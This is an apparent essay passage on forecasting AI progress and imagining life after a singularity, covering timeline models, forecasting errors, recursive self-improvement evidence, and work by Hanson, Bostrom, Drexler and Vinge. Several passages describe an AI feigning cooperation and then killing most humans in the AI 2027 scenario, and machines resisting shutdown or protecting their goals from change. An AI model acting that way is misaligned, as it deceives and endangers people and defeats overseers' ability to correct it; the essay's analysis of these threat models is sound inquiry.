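During 2025, the authors kept pushing back their dates for the next stage. The median date for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also moved later that year. Then, in the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

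The simplest of the Project's models shows why these dates are unstable. It assumes that engineers code *u* times as fast with AI, and that the extra speed, *u* − 1, doubles at regular intervals. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to *u* = 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that would take 21 months, until roughly May 2028.

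Nobody knows *u* very well, however. Anthropic employees' answers averaged 4 in an April survey, and a METR study suggested values as low as 1.04. With everything else unchanged, the wait is 13 months if *u* is 4 and 44 months if it is 1.04. The authors also assume that everyone goes as fast as the technology allows. They decided not to forecast whether governments or companies would slow progress, so the dates leave out the kind of event that both scenarios predicted worst.

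### Errors in both directions

Kokotajlo's essay came out in the same month as a set of numerical forecasts. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by mid-2022 and a little over 50 per cent in 2025, four years ahead. The score reached 50.3 per cent in June 2022, three years earlier than they had predicted.

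The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran a longer tournament in 2022 with AI specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters had earned their records mostly on questions about politics and economics over a year or so, where forecasts of little change are usually right.

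By 2025, forecasters had come to expect rapid gains on benchmarks, and some overestimated them. Respondents to a survey about that year predicted a higher score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, than any system achieved. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score, mid-2022 (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
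| Olympiad gold by 2025 (superforecasters) | 2.3% chance | Achieved in July 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

Individual forecasters who expected the most progress were often wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several examples. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. The post rates Musk's prediction as mostly false and the other as false.

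Forecasters can still be far too cautious. In 2026 a group of researchers studied how hard a problem AI can solve without writing out any reasoning. Extrapolating a trend from 2019 to April 2026, they predicted that the time horizon for such problems might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's new model was already at about 30 minutes in September 2026, five months after their data ended.

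Early errors in benchmark forecasts were very large and mostly in one direction, while later errors were smaller and went in both directions. Revenue grew faster than forecasters expected in 2025. The wider effects that people had feared or hoped for, such as mass propaganda or a change in public attention, were mostly smaller than expected.

Even correct forecasts of benchmark scores would leave open whether human-level AI will follow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher scores, but that the two forecasts need not go together. Two people can agree on every score for the next five years and still disagree about human-level AI if one of them thinks benchmark scores are weak evidence about it.

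### Is the feedback strong enough?

Whether any of this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose one generation of AI takes a year to develop and the next takes six months because the first one helped. If the intervals keep halving, as in Yudkowsky's sketch, progress keeps accelerating. But if the third generation takes five months and the fourth slightly less than five, progress levels off at little more than double the original speed. The first halving is consistent with either outcome.

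Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's finding surprised its own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback that Good described.) Mowshowitz was not surprised and thinks they should have expected it. He puts Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, so the company has apparently caught up on a prediction that the authors had marked as far behind schedule. *AI 2027* had predicted a speed-up of 1.9 times in software research by the end of 2026, which isn't quite the quantity METR estimated but is strikingly close.

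In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam doubts that such measures mean what people think they mean. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on how their staff use AI. The AI had an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*'s original forecast was more than 100 times too high. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

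Part of this gap is a matter of definition, because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. If we allow the full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates are still three or four times too long, which is a serious error. A constant gap would also cause only a short delay while growth stayed exponential. Even a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening, but five months of data from one company is weak evidence.

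He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration may last only as long as the funding does. METR ruled out one version of this explanation because it is confident that Anthropic had not begun to increase its training compute more quickly. METR thinks a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't have kept it going for so long. Most of the evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

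One published figure gives a hint about the friction involved. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If progress as a whole only doubled, Amdahl's law implies that a share *s* of the work did not speed up at all, where

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/12) = 2.

Solving this gives *s* = 5/11, or about 45 per cent. Progress could then never become more than 2.2 times as fast unless AI began to speed up that share too. But METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks, and the 12 may be too high. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

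### Machines that forecast

Machines might extend human foresight if it is too slow or too limited. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus forecasting tournament with hundreds of human entrants. Machine forecasters have since begun to win such tournaments.

AI forecasters have an advantage when change speeds up. A person can't revise a forecast every few minutes, but a program can do so for thousands of questions at once, so it could keep replacing one short-range forecast with another. Faster change would also give it more practice. If change were ten times as fast, a forecast covering twenty years of change at the usual pace could be checked after two, so the program would soon learn how good its long-range judgement was.

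Keeping the forecast horizon the same in calendar time is much harder. Forecasts of a chaotic system last for (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), where λ is the rate at which errors grow, Δ is the tolerable error and δ is the starting error. If everything runs *k* times faster, λ becomes *k*λ, so Δ/δ must be raised to the power *k* to keep the same horizon. A forecaster who could manage with a starting error of a tenth of the tolerable one would need a hundredth if the pace doubled, and a ten-billionth if it rose tenfold. AI progress isn't known to be chaotic in this sense, but where it is, the accuracy needed to keep the same horizon grows exponentially with the pace of change.

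Sceptics can also point out that these contests measure a narrow skill. The organisers write the questions, list the possible answers and wait a few months at most to score them. A machine that excels at this may lack the ability to notice a question nobody has asked, which Kokotajlo showed with the chatbots. METR's latest results partly support this doubt. In one task it asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but it is much harder to check the choice of a research direction this way.

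That weakness may not last, since models have improved quickly on most measured tasks. But the best AI forecasters would probably rely on the same technology as the AI driving progress. To foresee the next generation of AI, such a forecaster would have to work out what its successors would discover, and Popper's argument against predicting one's own future knowledge would then apply to machines too.

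## Attempts to describe life after a singularity

People have been describing life after a singularity for as long as others have called it unknowable. Nobody can judge the accuracy of these descriptions yet, but we can check each author's assumptions, how the conclusions follow from them, and what evidence would count against those conclusions.

### A thirty-gram seed

The most careful descriptions cover machines and mostly leave out society. Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), calls his method exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* (2010) explains that exploratory engineers design products nobody can make yet, to learn what a future factory could produce. Drexler's model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who had shown by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen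 could reach orbit. Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, the fuel tanks or the guidance system, according to Fourmilab, but he only had to show that the rocket was physically possible.

Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes the results of exploratory engineering as lower bounds on what future technology can do. That largely protects them from Popper's argument about new knowledge, because new knowledge can show that more is possible but can't make the results false unless the physics behind them was wrong. For example, a later invention might get people into orbit more cheaply, but it couldn't stop Tsiolkovsky's rocket from working.

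Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) used the method in *Eternity in six hours* to examine whether people could send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to reproduce, under their own control, anything that happens in nature, and that people can automate any task they can perform.

To estimate the machine's weight, they looked at things that already copy themselves. A bacterium weighs less than a trillionth of a gram, and a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. A machine designed in detail in 1980 would have weighed 500 tons. They chose 30 grams, including the computer and the arms, and repeated their calculations for 500 tons.

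A launcher at home can get the machine up to speed, but the machine has to carry its own fuel for stopping. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

v = c tanh(u ln(m₀/m₁)).

Here v is the speed to lose, c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of c, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking. For a fusion rocket, u is about 0.084. To slow a final mass of 30 grams from 80 per cent of the speed of light to a stop, the probe needs a starting mass of 13.6 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15. They would send two probes to each of the 762 million galaxies within reach at that speed, in case dust destroys one.

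To power the launch, they take Mercury apart. A square kilometre of solar panels on the surface runs the first mining machines, which turn rock into more solar collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun. Those collectors then power more mining. If each round takes five years, the planet lasts 31 years, and most of it goes in the last four. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the collectors turn a third of that into useful power and the launcher wastes half, launching all the probes takes

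1.37 × 10³⁰ / (3.8 × 10²⁶ × ⅓ × ½) ≈ 21,600 seconds,

or six hours.

| Rocket used for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to launch all probes | Same, with a 500-ton machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

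Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust their weakest figures, and small errors in them have large effects. If the fusion rocket turned half as much of its fuel into energy, each probe would have to weigh about 3,000 tonnes and the launch would take 50 days, still a trivial delay on a journey of billions of years. Dust is a more serious problem. They calculate that about one probe in 31 would survive the longest journeys at 99 per cent of the speed of light, so they plan to send 40 to each galaxy. With ten times as much dust, about one in 740 trillion would survive.

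The plan depends on a long chain of steps all working, and people tend to find such stories too convincing. But most of the steps have substitutes. For instance, a probe might brake against a galaxy's magnetic field and hardly need a rocket. If ten steps each have an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all work is only 11 per cent. If every step also has an independent backup that is just as likely to work, that chance rises to 66 per cent.

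This shows what people could at least do, but not whether anyone will want to. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that one determined group would be enough, such as a religious movement, rebels fleeing a government, or a government sending police probes ahead to stop them. If so, the same should be true of aliens. They estimate that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. Nobody seems to have come, which may mean that nobody is out there, but we would see the same thing if the journey were much harder than it looks or if hardly anyone cared to make it.

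Drexler has sometimes claimed more than his method can support. Edge's *Drexler's Law* gives his First Law as "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." This predicts what people will do, which no engineering calculation can establish. The summary of his Oxford lecture, Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), is narrower in scope and offers answers to "a limited yet illuminating range of questions".

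In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson, who calls Drexler one of his heroes, complains that Drexler's method gives almost no information about timing. He argues that Drexler's conclusions would be equally true if technology advanced at today's rate for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia while most people lived at subsistence level. Yet Drexler expected the change to be sudden, and thought that people would then feel they had enough and see less reason to fight. Hanson replies that most economists long ago gave up on the idea that people could ever have enough. He guesses that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology in 27 years, which would leave one to three centuries to go. A reader pointed out that this estimate assumed human minds would do the work.

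### A lifetime in a month

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) tries to describe a future society, as Drexler had described future machines. Hanson asks why there are so many more historians than futurists when people can influence only the future. The usual answer is that nobody can know the future, but he thinks people say this without having tried very hard. He supposes that, sometime in the next century or so, engineers learn to scan human brains and run working copies of them on computers. Each copy, which he calls an em (short for emulation), thinks and feels much as the original person did. He assumes that standard economics applies to ems as it does to people.

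His argument about wages shows how he works. Hanson told Gizmodo that once people can make em computers quickly, the wage for any job must fall to about

w = h + T/N + p,

where h is the cost of the hardware, T is the cost of training one em for the job, N is the number of copies that share that training, and p is whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for the work. Suppose that a year's computing for one em costs $500 and that training it as a tax lawyer costs $200,000. A human lawyer has to earn all of that back herself. If 10,000 copies of the trained em each work for a year, training adds only $20 to the cost of each, so a year of legal work costs little more than $520. As long as clients pay more than that, somebody can profit by making another copy, and wages keep falling until nobody can.

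No human could live on $520 a year, so the humans in Hanson's world have retired and live off their investments. The ems earn just enough to pay for their own computing. *The Age of Em* describes them as crowded into a few hot, dense cities, working most of the time and mostly in virtual reality. Most are temporary copies, deleted after one short task.

The cost of computing also determines how fast an em lives. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, an em has to pay more to run faster, and Hanson's baseline is an economy that doubles every month. In two years of human time, that economy would grow nearly 17-million-fold. But an em might run a thousand times as fast as a human, and would then experience a month as about 83 years. It would see its economy double about once in a human lifetime, whereas ours doubles about every 15 years.

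Bryan Caplan, the economist with the best record in Dan Luu's comparison of forecasters, criticized the details of Hanson's scenario on Econlib (2016). Hanson often infers how ems will behave from how humans usually behave, since ems are copies of humans. But he also expects nearly all ems to descend from about a thousand people. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. He concludes that most of Hanson's detail is roughly the opposite of what would happen. This is a strong objection to what Hanson writes about em friendship, love and religion, since a thousand people picked from eight billion could be very unusual. It doesn't weaken his argument about wages, because such workers would probably accept even lower pay.

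A bigger problem is that Hanson's scenario requires brain emulations, or ems, to arrive before other kinds of AI can do most jobs, and they may arrive too late or never. As of 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, and the programs taking over office work are language models trained on text. Hanson's wage formula still applies, since a company can copy a trained model as cheaply as an em, but most of what he inferred from human nature doesn't apply to language models.

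Hanson's forecast also depends on many premises, though he expected it to be useful in only 10 per cent or more of possible futures, and in at least 30 per cent if his main assumptions were right. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) adds that he stops before any era in which stranger minds might take over. Ems are weakly superhuman at most, so Hanson has described the kind of future that Vinge found easier to imagine.

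### Whose values win

In a 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom proposed a method that could, in principle, also apply to strongly superhuman minds. He argued that the rulers of a post-singularity world will have the technology to reshape it to suit their values, and that people will influence those values because they will either create the rulers or become them. A forecaster should therefore list the values that powerful people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, then work out which world would best satisfy each of them. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because history would follow one of a few tracks, each leading to a different final state.

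The method works only if the machine's values don't change, and Bostrom thought they wouldn't. He saw no reason why a sufficiently clever machine would reject a silly goal and find a worthier one, as people often assume. He thought a superintelligence could spend eternity turning the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one for that purpose.

He allowed that somebody might build such a thing by accident, which is a bigger difficulty than he made it sound. Influential people hold a fairly small range of values, but a machine could end up wanting any of an endless number of things by mistake, and these would include most of the tracks.

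Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that almost any goal could go with almost any level of intelligence, but that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. A machine that makes park benches and a machine that cures diseases both need energy and materials, and neither can do its job if somebody switches it off. A post on IEET, the site of a think tank on new technology, claims only that this idea makes superintelligent behaviour "slightly more predictable". That modest claim seems right, because a machine whose only goal was to finish one proof and then switch itself off would have no use for a galaxy. Bostrom had predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light, and this does hold for any goal that more matter would serve.

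*Direct specification*, a page of reading notes, lists two other ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. We could look at what its programmers intended, or, if it began as a copy of a human mind, we could expect it to keep human motives. Hanson's account of ems, which are emulated human brains, depends on their inheriting human motives. Caplan objects that employers would choose which people to copy, and so whose motives the ems inherit.

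Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* continues past the arrival of superintelligence with two alternative endings, which work much like Bostrom's tracks. In one, the AI has goals that its developers never intended. It cooperates for as long as it needs people, then kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the developers notice the problem in time and build an AI that obeys a small committee, which leaves that committee with enormous power. The endings share much of their technology, including fast-growing robot factories and expansion into space, and differ mostly in the AI's goals and whom it obeys.

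Dario Amodei stays closer to the present in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to act ten times as fast as everyone else, and considers what would worry a national security adviser. The comparison makes the problem easier to think about because powerful countries are familiar, but it only helps if the newcomers would behave enough like a country for the adviser's experience to apply. The last of his five groups of dangers covers indirect effects that nobody can list beforehand, much as Shimony added a catch-all to his scientific hypotheses.

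### What would people do all day?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that everything has gone well: technology has reached its limits, politics works tolerably, and machines do every job better than people can. Most forecasts stop there, but Bostrom goes on to ask what would be left for people to do.

Losing their jobs would be the smaller problem for people, because they could take up hobbies. But many hobbies also serve a practical purpose, which technology could remove. Somebody who jogs to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and somebody who wants to speak Spanish could have a machine write it into her brain. Bostrom thinks pleasure would survive this, along with rich experiences and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get the ball into the hole with a club. They would also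 keep their ties to one another. A machine with a better voice couldn't take your place if a friend wanted you to sing at her wedding.

Chess gives some support to Bostrom's claim that people can keep doing an activity after it stops being useful. A phone can now beat the world champion, yet millions of people still play, and they would rather watch two grandmasters than two computers. But chess players have ordinary human brains, so they still get bored and enjoy winning. In Bostrom's world, people could edit their own boredom, and nobody has studied hobbies under those conditions.

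He writes about the part of the future that Paul and Nagel thought hardest to imagine, so it helps that he mostly asks what would be worth doing and less often what it would feel like. We could hardly prove him wrong by observation, since he doesn't predict that such a world will come about. A critic would have to show that his assumptions conflict. For instance, technology can't give everyone first place in the same race, so people who care about winning would still lack something.

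Ray Kurzweil is more confident about what abstract thought can achieve. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, differs from Vinge in using "singularity" to mean a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil says he finds it hard to see past this event, but he thinks people have "sufficient powers of abstraction to make meaningful statements" about life afterwards.

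Kurzweil is probably right that we can say something meaningful about life after a singularity, since Carnot made a meaningful statement about diesel engines seventy years before they existed. But Kurzweil's statements are much less secure than Carnot's. He writes that the machines will be human, even if they are not biological. This is nearly true by definition, because he describes humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits, and a machine could do that without resembling us in any other way. He also expects the new intelligences to look like devoted servants to people who choose to remain as they are. In an imaginary conversation, he has a machine from 2048 profess reverence for its biological ancestors. He gives no argument for this reverence, and descent alone doesn't guarantee it, since many children don't revere their parents.

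### Onstage and offstage

Novelists need characters who do things, so they can't describe life after a singularity only in the abstract. Vinge followed his own advice about superhumans in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters miss the singularity because they spend those years inside bubbles in which time stands still. When they come out, the rest of humanity has been gone for about fifty million years, and they argue over whether something killed it or it turned into something greater. The plot centers on a murder, which a human detective can solve.

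In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of nature instead, so that superhuman minds can exist only far from the centre of the galaxy. He explained that dividing the galaxy into zones let him try out different possibilities. In the Slow Zone, where Earth lies, technical progress levels off within a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as an era of failed dreams. Starships there run on software that is thousands of years old, and programming has become a kind of archaeology.

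Other writers have depicted the singularity and its aftermath directly. Vinge (2005) gives Charles Stross's *Accelerando* as an example of a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, and Greg Bear's "Blood Music" as an example of a hard one, which might take less than a hundred hours. Stross follows one family for three generations while machines dismantle the inner planets to build computers. Software takes over much of the economy, and no human can take part in its dealings and remain human. The reader sees these minds only through their effects on everyone else.

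Greg Egan, an Australian writer, came closest to doing what Campbell said nobody could do. *Diaspora* (1997) opens with the birth of a software mind and follows it from its first sensations until it becomes self-aware. Readers can follow this because Egan modelled his minds on human ones, so he has not shown that a person can imagine a better kind of mind. Even so, Vinge wrote in 1998 that reading Egan had made him suspect that his own form of optimism was "homey and conservative".

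Vinge tried to describe such a world directly in a short essay for a British science-fiction convention in 1996. He compared posthuman minds to bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that the solutions of those that lose out survive, and to companies, which can fail without anybody dying. In his sketch, a network holds billions of reasoning machines with no firm boundaries between them. Very large minds form to work on a hard problem, then break up into smaller ones, some perhaps only human-sized. Minds no longer die when they lose a competition, but none keeps a lasting self. He introduced the sketch as "one possible flavor of unknowability", adding a "sic" to mark the joke.

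Stories set after a singularity show that people can imagine some version of that world. They are weak evidence about what it would actually be like, because novelists have to invent so much of the detail.

### What would survive?

In 1998, Yudkowsky objected to all such attempts. He argued that when people try to imagine something unknown, they fill the gaps with default assumptions that come from evolution, the behaviour of everyday physical objects, and the game theory of mortal creatures. He claimed that none of the three would survive a singularity. He also suggested testing any argument about life afterwards by asking whether you could program it into an AI that starts with no assumptions.

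This is a good test. Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket calculation passes because the AI would need only physics and arithmetic, but Kurzweil's prediction of reverence does not, because a blank AI has no reason to revere anybody. Whether Yudkowsky's larger claim is right depends on which of our assumptions we examine.

Forecasts based on **physical limits** hold up best. Yudkowsky complained that everyday physics wastes matter. A basketball in flight uses septillions of tiny parts to trace one simple curve, and a superintelligence would put them to better use as a computer. But that computer would still need energy, and its signals still couldn't travel faster than light. A discovery in fundamental physics could undermine more of these forecasts, though mainly those about what will stay impossible. Kurzweil thought there were hints of a way around the speed of light. If somebody found one,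 Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would still work, although nobody would have a reason to launch them. But a forecast that no government could ever rule two galaxies, because its orders would take millions of years to arrive, would be wrong.

**Selection** is less secure. Evolution requires things that copy themselves with variations, some of which leave more copies than others. A superintelligence could stop this by copying itself perfectly and destroying any variants, so Yudkowsky was right that evolution might end. Where it continues, its effect depends on the number of generations. Suppose 1 per cent of a population has a trait that doubles the number of offspring its carriers leave. The trait reaches about 4 per cent of the population after two generations and 99.99 per cent after twenty.

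Hanson once predicted that interstellar colonists would evolve to spread as fast as possible and leave nothing useful behind. He assumed that they would travel in short hops, with a new generation at every stop. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that two steps may be enough to settle everything within reach if probes go almost straight to their destinations, which would leave few generations for selection to act on. Selection could act much faster on ems, which are emulations of human brains. If an employer can copy the best worker every day, selection could transform the workforce within a month.

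**Competition** depends on facts that could change. The theorems of game theory will remain true, but they apply only if there is more than one agent and the agents want things they can't all have. Yudkowsky doubted that either condition would hold. Scarcity seems fairly likely to persist, even in a very rich world. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts. If that doubled every month along with Hanson's economy, it would reach the Sun's entire output after 44 doublings, in less than four years, while Armstrong and Sandberg allow 31 years just to build the collectors needed to capture that output.

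The number of agents is much harder to foresee. In Hanson's scenario, wages fall because rival owners of copies undercut one another, whereas a single ruler could set wages at any level or abolish them. Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might be no independent competitors. In Vinge's sketch, it is unclear how to count agents, since two minds might merge within hours.

The argument for **fixed goals** is stronger than people often expect. A machine that wants park benches and foresees losing interest in them can also foresee that this would lead to fewer benches, so it has a reason to prevent the change. But this assumes a mind with one definite goal and the means to protect it. People have many vague goals, and transformative experiences can change them, so the argument is much weaker if the future's rulers start out human.

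In 1998, Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would discover what was truly good and pursue it, whatever its makers had intended. He later abandoned this view. If he had been right, all of Bostrom's tracks would have led to the same place, so the outline of the future would have been fixed, though nobody living before the singularity could have said what it was.

How much an agent's goals shape the world also depends on how much competition it faces. If one agent rules, its values determine what the world looks like, and supply and demand may explain very little. If millions of agents compete on equal terms, those that spend resources on anything except growth will tend to lose ground, so the agents' original goals matter less. Bostrom's method suits a world with one ruling agent and Hanson's suits a competitive one, but a forecaster can't use either method to work out which world to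 expect.
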